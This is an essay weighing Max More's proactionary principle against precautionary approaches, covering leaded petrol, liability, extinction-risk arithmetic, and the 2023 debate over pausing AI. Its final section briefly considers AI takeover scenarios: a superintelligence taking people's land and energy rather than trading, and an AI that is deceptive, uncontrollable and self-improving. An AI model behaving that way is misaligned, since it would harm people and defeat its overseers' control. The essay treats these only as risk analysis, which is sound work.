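Critics of precaution often mention Peru, where cholera killed nearly 3,000 people in 1991. According to a widely repeated account, officials had stopped chlorinating water because they feared that the by-products caused cancer. In a 2005 study, Tickner and a colleague blamed the epidemic mainly on poor water and sanitation systems, many of which had never had reliable chlorination. If any official did stop chlorinating for that reason, it was a terrible mistake, and the precautionary principle does not excuse it. Cholera is a serious threat to health, so a consistent supporter of precaution would have kept chlorinating the water.

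Precaution has also sometimes come far too late. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) includes a chapter on one such case, leaded petrol. In 1924, soon after American companies began adding a lead compound to petrol to stop engines from knocking, five workers died of lead poisoning at a refinery in New Jersey. The companies suspended sales, and the United States Surgeon General called a conference. Everyone there knew that lead was poisonous, but they disagreed about whether the small amounts in exhaust fumes would hurt the public. The physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that the poisoning would develop so slowly that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before people noticed.

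An expert committee found in 1926 that there were no good grounds for banning leaded petrol, and sales resumed. The committee recommended further research, but the industry paid for most of that research over the next four decades. The United States began to reduce lead in petrol only in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles in 1996. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters. By then several generations of children had grown up breathing lead, which damages the developing brain.

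In effect, the critics of leaded petrol had the burden of proof in 1926 and could not meet it, because the evidence they needed would come only from decades of exposure. More could reply that lead was a known poison, and that the scheduled reviews in later versions of his principle would have caught the mistake. The reviews might have helped if somebody independent had been collecting evidence. But his basic rule, that those who want a restriction must justify it, is very close to the one that failed with leaded petrol.

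### Who should have to prove what?

More calls it illegitimate to put the burden of proof on the innovator. He says that even the word "precaution" makes one side sound responsible and the other reckless. That is a fair point about rhetoric, though "proactionary" isn't neutral either. His more important claim is that the burden naturally belongs to the critics, and Sandin and colleagues offer a good argument against it. Anyone who has to act on uncertain evidence may restrict a safe product or permit a dangerous one. Deciding how much evidence to require means deciding which mistake is worse. That is a value judgment whichever way it goes, so demanding full proof of harm is no more scientific than demanding proof of safety.

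Who bears the burden of proof also affects how much people learn about risks. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends placing the burden on companies because they then have to research the risks of their products. If a product counts as safe until somebody proves otherwise, its maker has a reason not to look for dangers. The history of leaded petrol fits this argument, but it also shows that company-funded research needs independent checking.

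Supporters of precaution do not have to demand certainty. They can require critics to give some evidence of danger first, and then require the innovator to give reasonable evidence of safety, as drug companies already must. More is right to object to a standard of proof that nobody could meet, since it amounts to a ban, but his objection does not show that the burden of proof should always be on the critics.

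The Extropian Hal Finney thought the wording of the rule might matter less than the incentives of the people who apply it. When More circulated his nearly final text in November 2005, Finney replied that a businessman who takes a successful risk gets a significant reward, whereas a regulator "gets little or no reward and faces only the penalties from failure". More had said much the same about drug regulators in his Vermont lecture that July. Finney expected regulators to overestimate risks even under a policy that required them to be neutral. If he was right, replacing the precautionary principle with the proactionary principle would change less than More hoped.

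Finney imagined what he called a toy example, in which regulators would profit from the benefits of the technologies they allowed and be penalised equally for the harm. He thought this would immediately make them more favourable to innovation, but that policymakers would oppose it because it would reduce their control. He also wanted support for betting markets on future events and for "science courts", in which experts would argue disputed questions before judges.

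Finney's diagnosis is plausible, but his remedy would make regulators reckless about very dangerous products as well as bolder about ordinary ones, because they cannot lose more than they own. Suppose a regulator would gain $1 million if a technology succeeded and lose $1 million, everything they own, if it failed. With a 20 per cent chance of failure, approval is worth an average of $600,000 to them, whether failure would cost society $10 million or $10 billion. Benefits also tend to appear sooner than harms, so a regulator could collect the reward and retire before the harm came to light.

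Finney himself mentioned a complication from a business article that list members had recently discussed. The article suggested that executives fear failure too much but also underestimate risk in their forecasts, so the two errors may roughly cancel out. If the same is true of regulators, correcting only their fear would make their decisions worse.

### When there is nobody left to sue

More's last objection is that the precautionary principle bypasses the common law. Under common law, he says, people are liable for the injuries they cause, in proportion to how foreseeable the risk was. He compares precaution to a court order that stops an activity before trial, except that no court is involved and nobody pays if the order was a mistake.

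More's account of the law is slightly off. Foreseeability helps determine whether someone is liable, but compensation normally depends on the size of the injury. Common-law courts can also forbid an activity before it has hurt anyone if the threat is serious and imminent enough. More does have a point about accountability. A company that loses years to a mistaken ban usually gets no compensation, and neither do the patients who needed its product.

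Liability is effective when a factory poisons a neighbour's well, because the neighbour can show who did it and how much harm it did, and the owner, knowing this, has a reason to be careful. It works badly when the harm is spread thinly over many people. A child who lost a few IQ points to leaded petrol could not have shown which company's lead was responsible, or even that lead was the cause.

Liability also fails to deter when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a company worth $1 billion expects to make $200 million from a product that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, five times the profit, so the company should not sell the product. But the company can lose at most the $1 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 million, and the threat of a lawsuit will not stop it. Compulsory insurance would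 help if the insurer could cover the full damage, because the premium would then reflect the real risk.

If a product killed everyone, there would be no plaintiff, no court and no company to pay. The expected cost of lawsuits over the disaster would be zero however probable it was, and insurance would not help, because an insurer has no reason to charge for a risk that will never lead to a claim. The owners' wish to stay alive would restrain them somewhat, but they would count only their own deaths and those of people they care about, when the risk falls on billions of others. Since compensation after the event cannot deter such a harm, any deterrent has to take effect beforehand, as a licence, an inspection or a ban does. More wanted people to justify such measures before using them.

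## Can the proactionary principle handle a risk of human extinction?

Max More wrote the proactionary principle with drugs, crops and pesticides in mind. People can see any harm from these and correct a bad decision. A risk of human extinction has no precedent. Experts may disagree about whether the risk exists, the extinction may be decades away, and nobody could undo it. Under More's clauses, the lack of precedent, the uncertainty and the distance all count against acting on the risk, and only the size and permanence of the loss count in favour.

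### What the clauses imply

Suppose a company wants to release a microbe that digests plastic waste. Some biologists think there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that within thirty years its descendants will destroy the world's food plants and everyone will starve. Others think this is impossible. The government is considering a ban.

| Clause | Effect on the case for a ban | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | Weakens it | No past case can prove the danger |
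| Objective methods | Mixed | A devil's advocate would raise the danger, but there is little science to judge it by |
| Comprehensiveness | Mixed | Officials must count follow-on effects, but also the benefits lost |
| Significant probability and severity | Weakens it, read literally | 1 in 10,000 may not count as significant |
| Discount for adaptability | None | Nobody can adapt to being extinct, so there is nothing to discount |
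| Known threats before hypothetical ones | Weakens it | Nobody has ever observed such a disaster |
| Immediate threats before distant ones | Weakens it | The harm may be thirty years away |
| More certain threats before less certain ones | Weakens it | The experts disagree |
| Highest expected value | Strengthens it | The possible loss is enormous |
| Irreversible effects before temporary ones | Strengthens it | Extinction is permanent |
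| People make their own trade-offs | Unclear | Nobody can accept or refuse this risk alone |
| Later review | No help after a disaster | Nobody would be left to carry it out |

The test of significance matters most, because More allows a restriction only if the harm passes it. Read literally, it is two separate tests, and a 1 in 10,000 chance could fail the one on probability however many people might die. But in his opening statement More asks for measures "proportionate to the probability and magnitude of impacts", which suggests that a very large harm can make up for a low probability. On that reading the microbe passes easily. Regulators also act on probabilities below 1 in 10,000. The American agency's estimate of the cancer risk from Alar was less than half that.

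The preference for known threats can put the smaller risk of extinction first. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, estimates that an object at least a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once in half a million years, which is a 1 in 5,000 chance per century, and that it would probably take a larger one to kill everybody. Because such impacts have happened before, an asteroid is a known threat. The microbe is hypothetical, so a government that followed the preference would deal with asteroids first even if its own scientists thought the microbe far more dangerous. More wanted people to treat natural and technological risks equally, but the preference favours action on natural risks, because there has been much more time for examples of them to occur.

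In March 2008 More made the list of priorities slightly less suited to extinction risks. He deleted the item on risks to "human and other intelligent life", so the list still ranks non-lethal threats to health but no longer mentions lethal ones separately. He almost certainly didn't mean that lethal threats matter less, and he probably thought their importance was obvious. He also added a preference for proposals that are "more likely to be accomplished with the available resources". This favours cleaning up one polluted river over seeking an agreement among all governments, which a threat to the whole species may require.

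### A certain 100,000 lives or an expected 800,000

Suppose a government can afford only one of two measures. Measure A replaces an industrial solvent that is already killing people and will certainly save 100,000 lives. Measure B pays for inspections at laboratories that could release a microbe like the one above. It lowers by 1 in 10,000 the chance of an accident that kills all 8 billion people, so it saves an expected 8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000 lives.

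B has eight times the expected value of A, but A deals with a threat that is known, immediate and certain. Max More does not assign weights to these considerations, so an official could cite the principle in support of either measure. The lettered list in the November 2005 draft favors A if the official reads it as a strict ranking. Both measures protect human lives, so the items on other species and the environment do not separate them. The next item gives priority to immediate threats, and expected value comes last. If certainty only breaks ties, as a commenter at Econlib suggested, the principle favors B.

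The case for B does not require certainty about the figure of 1 in 10,000. Suppose the true reduction could instead be 1 in a million, which would save only 8,000 lives in expectation. B still has the higher expected value if the government thinks the larger figure has at least a 12 per cent chance of being right.

A reasonable person could still choose A, because there is a 99.99 per cent chance that B will make no difference to anyone. A government that follows expected value in thousands of small decisions can expect its losses and gains to average out, but this cannot happen with extinction, because no further decisions would follow it. This makes expected value a less reliable guide here. It is also a reason to take the danger more seriously, because no later success could make up for the loss.

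### Yudkowsky's objection

On 8 November 2005, after More asked the Extropians' mailing list for comments on his draft, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the principle was wrong for risks of human extinction. He was replying to Hal Finney, who supported the principle but doubted its advice on forecasting. Finney thought it relied on "inside" forecasts, in which people imagine how a project will unfold and tend to fool themselves. An "outside" forecast would look at how similar projects turned out, but Finney was not sure this would work any better for a technology unlike anything before it. There are also no similar cases to look at for human extinction.

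Yudkowsky agreed and added another bias, which he called defensibility. People often carry out a cost-benefit analysis to relieve their anxiety, or to avoid blame if something goes wrong. His example was a careful analysis he had written for his own friendly AI design, before realising that "Nature would have gone ahead and killed you anyway". He argued that anyone can perform a risk analysis, because it only requires them to quantify their ignorance, but that to survive they have to stop being ignorant, which can be arbitrarily difficult.

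He accepted More's case for applying the principle to medicines. He wrote that humanity survives 55 million deaths every year, so it makes sense to risk fatal side effects when a drug will save more people than it kills. Most people find this argument too brutal to face, because it means accepting that the proactionary principle will now and then kill a few thousand people "loudly, visibly, in full public view". He added that the precautionary principle "kills many more people, but silently".

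Yudkowsky compared humanity to a person who does not age but lives only until an accident or some other danger kills them. He argued that humanity has lasted this long because it has never faced a significant, recurring danger of extinction, and that once such dangers become possible, it will eventually die out unless the "window of vulnerability" is bounded and small. He called More's principle "the creed of someone who can never really be hurt" and concluded that people would not learn the right frame of mind for dealing with such dangers from it.

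The point about defensibility is a good criticism of More's clause on objective methods. The company could appoint disinterested experts, pay a devil's advocate, publish its forecast and still release a microbe that kills everyone. But no procedure can guarantee survival, and Yudkowsky did not propose a better one in his message. He also overstated his case by imagining that the ageless person must survive "at all costs", since extreme protective measures can be dangerous too.

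More does not seem to have replied on the list, but he had given the best available answer in Vermont that July. He called the freedom to innovate "critical to our future survival" because nature and other people constantly create new threats. Bostrom agreed that humanity would have no chance of avoiding existential disaster without technology. This is partly true by definition, because he counts a permanent failure to develop as a disaster, but it is also true that only an advanced society could deflect an asteroid. More's answer works against anyone who wants to halt technology altogether, but it does not help decide whether to forbid the microbe, because a country that forbids one organism can still build rockets to deflect asteroids.

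More's March 2008 version of the principle, published over two years after the exchange, still gave priority to known and immediate threats and made no exception for extinction.

### How long can a species take small risks?

Arithmetic supports Yudkowsky's claim about the window. As with the hundred laboratories, 100 independent risks of 1 per cent leave humanity a 37 per cent chance of survival (0.99¹⁰⁰). If humanity keeps running the same risk, that chance eventually falls to almost nothing. If the risk shrinks quickly enough, the chance can stay well above zero.

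| Yearly risk of extinction | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent every year | 37 per cent | None |
| 0.1 per cent every year | 90 per cent | None |
| 1 per cent at first, falling by a tenth each year | 90 per cent | 90 per cent |

If the yearly risk starts at 1 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the risks (1 per cent, 0.9 per cent, 0.81 per cent and so on) never add up to more than 10 per cent. So a species can survive a dangerous period if the danger shrinks fast enough, but keeping it small is not enough.

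Max More's principle assesses one activity at a time, which makes it easy to overlook how risks accumulate. An official might reasonably approve a project with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone if its benefits were large. After a thousand such approvals, the chance that one of the projects will end humanity is about 10 per cent. In the 2005 draft, More asks decision makers to consider how an activity interacts with other factors, but he does not ask anyone to track the total risk from all approved activities.

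The same arithmetic can support haste. Suppose humanity already faces a 1 per cent risk of extinction every year, and a new defensive technology would end that risk but has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone when people first use it. Using it now gives humanity a 95 per cent chance of survival. Waiting ten years gives at most about a 90 per cent chance, even if the technology becomes perfectly safe in that time. If the existing risk is only 0.1 per cent a year, waiting ten years carries about a 1 per cent risk of extinction, and is worthwhile if further work lowers the technology's risk from 5 per cent to less than 4.

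Bostrom used this kind of reasoning in 2002. He thought people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, and that it would be better for superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology because it could help them develop defences sooner. An Extropian who wants to hurry therefore has a respectable argument, but it depends on estimates of the existing danger and of how quickly safety work progresses, which a general preference for innovation cannot supply.

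### Errors that leave nobody to learn

In 2004 More wrote that being proactive means "not only anticipating before acting, but learning by acting". Two years earlier Bostrom had also called for a "proactive approach", but meant nearly the opposite. He argued that people have learned to deal with fires, epidemics and industrial accidents because these happen repeatedly and leave survivors. Human extinction would leave none, so people can't wait and see what happens, limit the damage and do better next time. Bostrom concluded that they have to foresee the threat, act before there is any harm, and accept the moral and economic drawbacks of doing so.

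Bostrom also argued that markets, which the Extropians trusted, may supply too little protection from extinction. Everyone benefits from that protection whether or not they have paid for it, so each person has an incentive to leave the cost to others. Decentralised trial and error therefore fails in two ways, since nobody survives to learn from the error and too few people may pay to prevent it.

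His argument does not refute everyone who praises trial and error. The science writer Ronald Bailey, a keynote participant at the 2004 summit, wrote that "humanity advances by trial and error", but he was discussing treatments to slow ageing. He expected these to arrive gradually, with plenty of chances to correct mistakes, which is reasonable for a medicine. Kevin Kelly made a much broader claim on The Technium, that the risks of a technology "have to be determined by trial and error in real life". If one of those risks is extinction, people using his method would discover it too late.

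More could also reply that he had mentioned anticipation as well as action, and that people can sometimes assess an extinction risk without taking it. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they did calculations to check. Bostrom mentions a similar argument about particle accelerators, that cosmic rays already collide in nature with far more energy than any accelerator can produce. Small meteor strikes also help scientists estimate the frequency of large ones. In such cases, More's rule to use the available science is adequate. For most of the gravest risks, though, Bostrom thought there was no precedent, even a small one.

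Bostrom and More differ most over what to do when scientists don't know whether something is dangerous. Bostrom argued that such a thing is risky for the purpose of making decisions, even if it later proves to have been harmless. He called this the core wisdom of the precautionary principle. More preferred to address known threats first, so under his rule the same ignorance gives a danger lower priority. But Bostrom did not support stronger versions of the precautionary principle, such as a rule about who bears the burden of proof. He thought they could easily become "unreasonably simplistic", a criticism that also applies to More's rule.

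### The cost of delay

More's best reason for haste was the number of people who will die before better technology arrives. In a 2003 article, "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom calculated a far larger loss from delay and still put safety first. He assumed that humanity could one day settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, which he took to have about 10¹³ stars. If each star supported 10 billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once. About that many potential lives would then be lost with each century of delay, which he rounded to 100 trillion every second. If minds could run on computers, the loss would be much larger. He used estimates of 10⁴² operations a second for the computers around one star and 10¹⁷ for one human mind, which gives 10³⁸ lives for each century of delay.

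Bostrom concluded from these numbers that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people can realistically bring settlement forward only by years or decades. If settlement could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1 per cent of the possible value, as would a one-percentage-point increase in the risk of extinction. A ten-year halt to research would therefore be worthwhile if it lowered that risk by more than 1 in 100 million. For someone who counts only the people alive in 2000 and expects a cure for ageing, the halt in the earlier example had to lower the risk by nine percentage points to be worthwhile.

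The huge difference comes from Bostrom's assumption that it is a loss if a possible person never exists. He was addressing utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, and he accepted that speed matters much more to anyone who cares only about existing people. He also assumed that settlement is possible and that the lives in question would be good. Another difficulty is that a ten-year halt might become permanent. Even a 1 in 100 million chance of that would double the expected loss from the halt in Bostrom's terms. More, who distrusted any authority able to enforce a halt, would surely have put the chance far higher.

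Steve Fuller objected to Bostrom's approach in an essay for IEET, a transhumanist think tank. He complained that Bostrom "treats risk as a threat rather than as an opportunity" and ignores the prospects that a radical upheaval might open up. This is a poor reply to concerns about extinction, because extinction opens up no prospects for anyone. Fuller also said that a disaster is much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it, which is probably true and has some force. Suppose a disaster that kills half of humanity is ten times as likely as one that kills everyone. Counting only people now alive, the smaller disaster is five times as important. If future generations also count, extinction could easily be more important.

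### A preference for reversible decisions

The futurist Jamais Cascio disliked both the precautionary and the proactionary principle, and in March 2006 he proposed a "reversibility principle" instead. The blog Sentient Developments reproduces his text in *Cascio's Reversibility Principle* (2006). When a beneficial technology might have serious but uncertain harms, he wanted decision makers to have "a strong bias towards the ability to step back and reverse the decision". He also wanted them to rely on science, consider unintended uses and interactions with existing systems, count the benefits of going ahead, and revisit the decision as they learn more. For example, engineers should design genetically modified organisms so that people can remove them from the environment if problems appear.

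Cascio was right to put reversibility first. More also prefers to prevent irreversible harm, but he weighs this against how certain and immediate a harm is. Under Cascio's rule, the company would have to show that it could recall its microbe, or at least build in a reliable way for it to die out. It could do this without settling whether the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million.

The rule is harder to apply when both choices have permanent effects, as when people die waiting for a medicine to be approved. Cascio doubted whether reversal is always possible and whether anyone can predict the outcomes well enough, and he offered his idea as a heuristic that need not always be decisive. The blog post adds that companies will not willingly withdraw profitable products, that bans create black markets, and that armed forces never abandon a weapon for being too dangerous. The last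 claim is too strong, since the United States gave up biological weapons. But a government cannot make people forget how to build something, so the knowledge may remain even after a company recalls the product.

### Precaution only against ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle*, the risk analyst Nassim Taleb, with Read, Douady and colleagues (2014), argues for a very strict precautionary principle that is rarely used. They distinguish ordinary harm from ruin, a loss so complete that recovery is impossible, as when a gambler has nothing left to bet. If harm would stay local, they recommend normal cost-benefit analysis. If it could spread through a whole system and destroy it, they would require the people proposing the action to show with near-certainty that the action is safe.

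They give three main reasons. First, anyone who keeps taking a small risk of ruin will eventually be ruined, as in the arithmetic above, though not if the risk shrinks quickly enough. Second, evidence of ruin arrives too late to be useful. Third, greater uncertainty calls for more caution because it makes extreme outcomes more likely, whereas under More's clauses it lowers a threat's priority.

Restricting the precautionary principle to risks of ruin answers several objections to it. A pedestrian's death does not spread to everybody else, so someone who followed the principle could still cross a road, which critics deny. The principle also does not require precautions against the Loch Ness monster, which could not harm anyone far from the lake even if it existed. Taleb and his colleagues accept small amounts of nuclear power for the same reason.

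Taleb and his colleagues also share some of the Extropians' reasoning. They argue that progress has come from bottom-up tinkering in which mistakes stay small, and that engineers cannot predict what will happen when they intervene in a complex system. More had used much the same argument against central planners, without extending it to inventors. Taleb and his colleagues apply it to inventors too, and conclude that governments should severely limit genetically modified crops, which can spread and cross-breed with wild plants.

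Biologists have challenged that example. A response on the website of the Parrott Lab, a plant-science group at the University of Georgia, describes the feared sequence as the spread of modified genes, a worldwide monoculture and then a disease that destroys it, and says this "totally ignores biological realities and constraints". Taleb and his colleagues reply that experts on plants are not experts on rare events, just as a carpenter who builds roulette wheels is not an expert on the odds. They are right that the absence of a disaster so far proves little. Farmers have grown genetically modified crops widely for about thirty years, but even a technology with a 10 per cent yearly chance of causing ruin would get through thirty years 4 per cent of the time, and one with a much smaller risk would probably have caused no disaster yet. But a probability theorist has to ask a biologist whether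 a harmful gene could spread worldwide. Someone has to decide which risks belong in the category of ruin, and the dispute over the microbe would become a dispute about whether it belongs there.

Taleb and his colleagues treat ruin as an infinite loss because it lasts for ever, so any probability of it above zero outweighs any benefit. This also creates a mathematical problem when every option carries some risk of ruin. Suppose releasing the microbe has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity, and banning it has a 1 in a million chance, because the microbe might have prevented some other disaster. Both expected losses are infinite, so the calculation cannot show that the ban is a hundred times safer. Bostrom avoids this with his maxipok rule, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential disaster. It requires only a comparison of the two probabilities. He rejects maximin,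 joking that it would have everyone "start partying as if there were no tomorrow", because people can never remove every risk of extinction and the worst case is therefore always the end of the world.

Taleb and his colleagues distrust even protective technologies. They prefer removing the source of a threat to adding something new to fight it, because the addition may create another systemic risk. This worry is sensible when the addition is a self-copying machine that patrols the biosphere for hostile ones. But nobody can remove the source of an asteroid strike, and a strict ban on new interventions would leave people with no defence against it.

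### An exemption within More's own text

More could have kept most of his principle and added a short exception for cases where independent experts find a credible way for an activity to end humanity or permanently cripple it. In those cases, decision makers would set aside the preferences for addressing known, immediate and certain threats, and compare measures by how much each one raises the chance of survival, along with its other advantages and drawbacks. They would then choose measure B over measure A, and the government could consider banning the microbe without waiting for proof.

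This would not be enough if the experts were deadlocked, because the critics would still bear the burden of proof. The exception would therefore also have to shift that burden to the company, but only after the critics had shown that the danger was credible. The company would then have to bring the risk below an agreed limit or show that it could contain the microbe.

More had good reasons of his own to accept this. He put the burden of proof on critics because the freedom to innovate is valuable to humanity, and it has no value if there are no people left. He also relied on "humanity's evolving ability to adapt to and remedy any undesirable side-effects", which does not extend to extinction. His 2008 text gives some support for an exemption, because it requires a review soon enough to correct a mistake, and if nobody could correct one after the microbe's release, the review would have to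 come first. Most readers would not find an exemption there, however, because the clause is about revisiting a decision after conditions have changed.

More might still have refused to make an exception for extinction risks. In his reply to Bill Joy, he had called mere survival inadequate, and he feared the authority that would have to enforce such an exception. Bostrom points out that a single breach could be fatal with some technologies, so the rules would have to apply everywhere. In Vermont, More had warned that global regulation could end with the most restrictive policies "imposed on all of us".

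### Could a tiny probability justify anything?

The exemption is also open to abuse, because nearly any restriction seems minor beside the possible loss of everyone. Suppose the imaginary food colouring had a 1 in 10¹⁹ chance of killing all of humanity, rather than of giving someone cancer. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, the expected loss is less than a billionth of one life, which is too small to worry about. If we count the 10²³ people who could live in Bostrom's supercluster at one time, it is 10,000 lives, and a ban would seem urgent. If we count his 10³⁸ computer-based lives, it is 10¹⁹ lives, more than a billion times the number of people alive today.

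Yudkowsky recognised the difficulty and in 2007 named it "Pascal's mugging". A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people. The threat is almost certainly false, but if the number is large enough, the expected loss still exceeds five dollars. Yudkowsky thought that nobody should pay and that the reasoning must be flawed. His criticism of More did not depend on this reasoning, because he was concerned with dangers large enough to kill humanity fairly soon if they kept recurring. Bostrom was also concerned with large risks, though he added that even a total risk of 1 per cent would deserve very serious attention.

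One answer is that banning something and allowing it usually both carry a tiny probability of catastrophe. Banning the colouring might, by an equally remote chain of events, prevent the discovery that would have saved humanity. Without evidence for either story, there is no reason to base the decision on one of them. The biologists who fear the microbe have to describe how it could attack food plants and show that this is more likely than a disaster the microbe would prevent.

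Another answer is a *de minimis* rule, but its limit has to apply to the total risk. If regulators ignored any risk below 1 in 10,000, a company could divide a dangerous programme into many small projects and get each one approved.

Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticise this way of thinking about existential risk. They argue that expected-value methods are hard to justify when people are so uncertain, and warn of "response risk", the danger that the response to a threat will itself do harm. Bostrom's own advice illustrates this danger. He wrote that if a country refused to regulate a technology that would probably destroy the biosphere, other states might have to attack it before it had used any violence. He attached strict conditions, including trying persuasion first, using no more force than necessary and perhaps compensating the country's people. In his example, disaster is nearly certain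 unless they act. If the chance of disaster were only 1 in 10,000, attacking a nuclear-armed state could well be more likely to end humanity than leaving its laboratories alone.

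## Does the proactionary case against pausing AI succeed?

In March 2023 people began to argue seriously about halting AI development because it might end humanity. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky did not sign it. In a TIME article on 29 March, he wrote that the letter was "asking for too little" and called for a complete shutdown.

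Max More opposed both proposals. His case is good against a permanent ban but much weaker against a short pause after developers have built a dangerous system and before they release it.

### More's reply to the open letter

More answered in an essay, "Against AI Doomerism, For AI Progress". *AI Apocalypse* (Lincoln Cannon, 2023) quotes him as calling the six-month moratorium "a terrible idea" and tougher measures "even worse". He argued that people have wrongly predicted global disasters for centuries, partly because they enjoy imagining the apocalypse. He therefore wanted strong evidence before anyone took such a claim seriously. The record does show that people predict disaster too readily, but it could not include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would have been left to record it.

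Max More also thought a pause would backfire. China and Russia would probably ignore it and might use the time to catch up. Computer chips would keep improving, so developers could make a sudden leap once the pause ended, a problem known as hardware overhang. Medical research, including work on ageing, would lose the help of better AI. More concluded that steady progress might be safer than a stop followed by a rush.

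More accepted some safeguards. According to Cannon, he opposed connecting powerful AI to dangerous systems, wanted a reasonable degree of transparency, and preferred special-purpose AI to general AI. The last preference is more cautious than it looks, because the leading laboratories were trying to build general AI. A company that followed his advice would have given up work that it would only have postponed under the open letter's proposal.

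Max More doubted that a superintelligence would harm people, because it could gain by trading with them. He relied on comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both benefit from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or cook 100 meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook ten meals. In the time the machine takes to cook ten meals, it could write ten reports. If it instead trades the person five reports for ten meals, it comes out five reports ahead. The person also gains, because they could have written only one report in the hour they spent cooking.

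However, the person also uses land and energy. If the machine could use these to run a copy of itself, the copy would cook 100 meals in the same hour, so the machine would gain more by taking the land and energy than by trading with the person. Comparative advantage shows that trade is better than no contact, but not that it is better than theft. More added that there would probably be many AIs with conflicting goals, so no single one could take over. The AIs might well restrain one another, but that would not protect people who owned something all the AIs wanted.

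### How many things have to go wrong?

In a second essay, "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity", More tried to explain more exactly why doom was unlikely, using a list of eight conditions from the writer Rohit Krishnan. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to be truly intelligent, agentic (able to pursue goals by itself), able to act in the world, uncontrollable, unique, alien in its morality, self-improving and deceptive. If all eight are necessary, the chance of catastrophe is the product of their probabilities. That is 0.4 per cent if each condition has a probability of 50 per cent, but 43 per cent if each has a probability of 90 per cent.

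This method easily produces a number that is too small. The conditions are not independent, since an AI that is intelligent, deceptive and able to improve itself is also more likely to be uncontrollable. They are also not all necessary, since several uncontrollable AIs could be as dangerous as one.

The futurist David Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, objected that AI could cause a catastrophe in many ways. Someone might configure it badly or hack it, it might meet conditions that its makers had not foreseen, or several AIs might interact unexpectedly. He therefore wanted to add probabilities instead of multiplying them. If four independent routes to disaster each have a 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one disaster is about 19 per cent. But Wood also said that a catastrophe would need adverse developments in at least two areas at once, which calls for some multiplication. The right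 method is to multiply the probabilities of the steps within each route and then combine the routes.

In a comment under Wood's article on 26 June 2023, More admitted that he had been "uneasy about the multiplicative approach", and he accepted Wood's method for AI risks as a whole. He still thought his list of obstacles suited the specific scenario Yudkowsky had described. That is a reasonable defence of the list, but anyone deciding on a pause needs to know the total risk, including from scenarios Yudkowsky did not describe.

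Wood also complained that More offered only two choices, to stop AI out of fear or to hurry towards its benefits. He compared humanity to travellers who see a fertile valley beyond a dangerous river. They can turn back or plunge in, but they can also look for a safer crossing or build a bridge. More denied overlooking this. His essay ended by proposing measures that would slow AI down compared with doing nothing, such as holding its creators and users liable for harm and requiring product recalls. He said that if he had wanted speed above all else, he would have asked for AI companies to be exempt from liability.

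More was right about what he had proposed, but liability cannot deter a disaster that leaves nobody to sue. Wood wanted regulators to tolerate mistakes that cause local harm but treat the risk of global ruin differently, much as Nassim Taleb and his colleagues had proposed. More did not reject this in principle, but he doubted that a government department for AI would behave so sensibly. Agencies respond to their own incentives, and the industries they regulate often capture them; he gave American nuclear regulation as an example. His doubt is a good reason to design the regulator carefully, or to find another way of slowing AI down, but it does not show that slowing down would be a mistake.

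### How many lives would a pause cost?

More's best argument for speed remains the number of people who die while they wait. Whether it outweighs the danger is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that:

- 170,000 people die every day, and 8.2 billion are alive now;
- superintelligence, if it goes well, would prevent nearly all these deaths as soon as it arrived;
- a pause would delay its arrival by exactly the length of the pause;
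- only people now alive count, and each of their deaths counts equally.

A one-year pause would then lead to the deaths of 62 million people, or 0.76 per cent of those now alive. Extinction would kill everyone, so the pause would prevent more expected deaths than it causes if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points.

| Length of pause | Deaths from the delay | Reduction in extinction risk needed to break even |
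|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 31 million | 0.4 percentage points |
| 1 year | 62 million | 0.8 percentage points |
| 5 years | 310 million | 3.8 percentage points |
| 10 years | 620 million | 7.6 percentage points |

Whether a pause could save more lives than it loses depends on the initial risk. Suppose that a year of safety research removes a tenth of the risk. If the risk is 20 per cent, a one-year pause lowers it by two percentage points and saves an expected 164 million lives, more than the 62 million lost to the delay. If the risk is 2 per cent, the pause saves an expected 16 million. The pause breaks even at an initial risk of about 7.6 per cent.

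The argument about ageing is therefore not enough by itself. Max More's case also requires that the risk is small, that safety research would achieve little during a pause, or that the pause would create new dangers, such as the hardware overhang. If a one-year pause cut the risk by two percentage points but the rush afterwards added 1.5, the net reduction of half a point would not justify the deaths from ageing during the pause.

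The assumptions are generous to More about how long a pause would delay a cure for ageing. The open letter asked laboratories to stop training more powerful systems, so medical researchers could have kept using existing ones. With or without a pause, new drugs would have needed clinical trials, and hospitals would have needed time to adopt them. If a one-year pause delayed the cure by only three months, it would have to lower the risk by just 0.19 points.

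### Bostrom's risky operation

Nick Bostrom has recently come much closer to More's view of delay. His early work counted future generations and put safety far ahead of speed, and in 2015 Steve Fuller, writing for IEET, called his approach to risk "precautionary rather than proactionary". In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive. He compares building superintelligence to having a dangerous operation for a disease that will otherwise be fatal, and he rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette, in which the player has no illness to cure.

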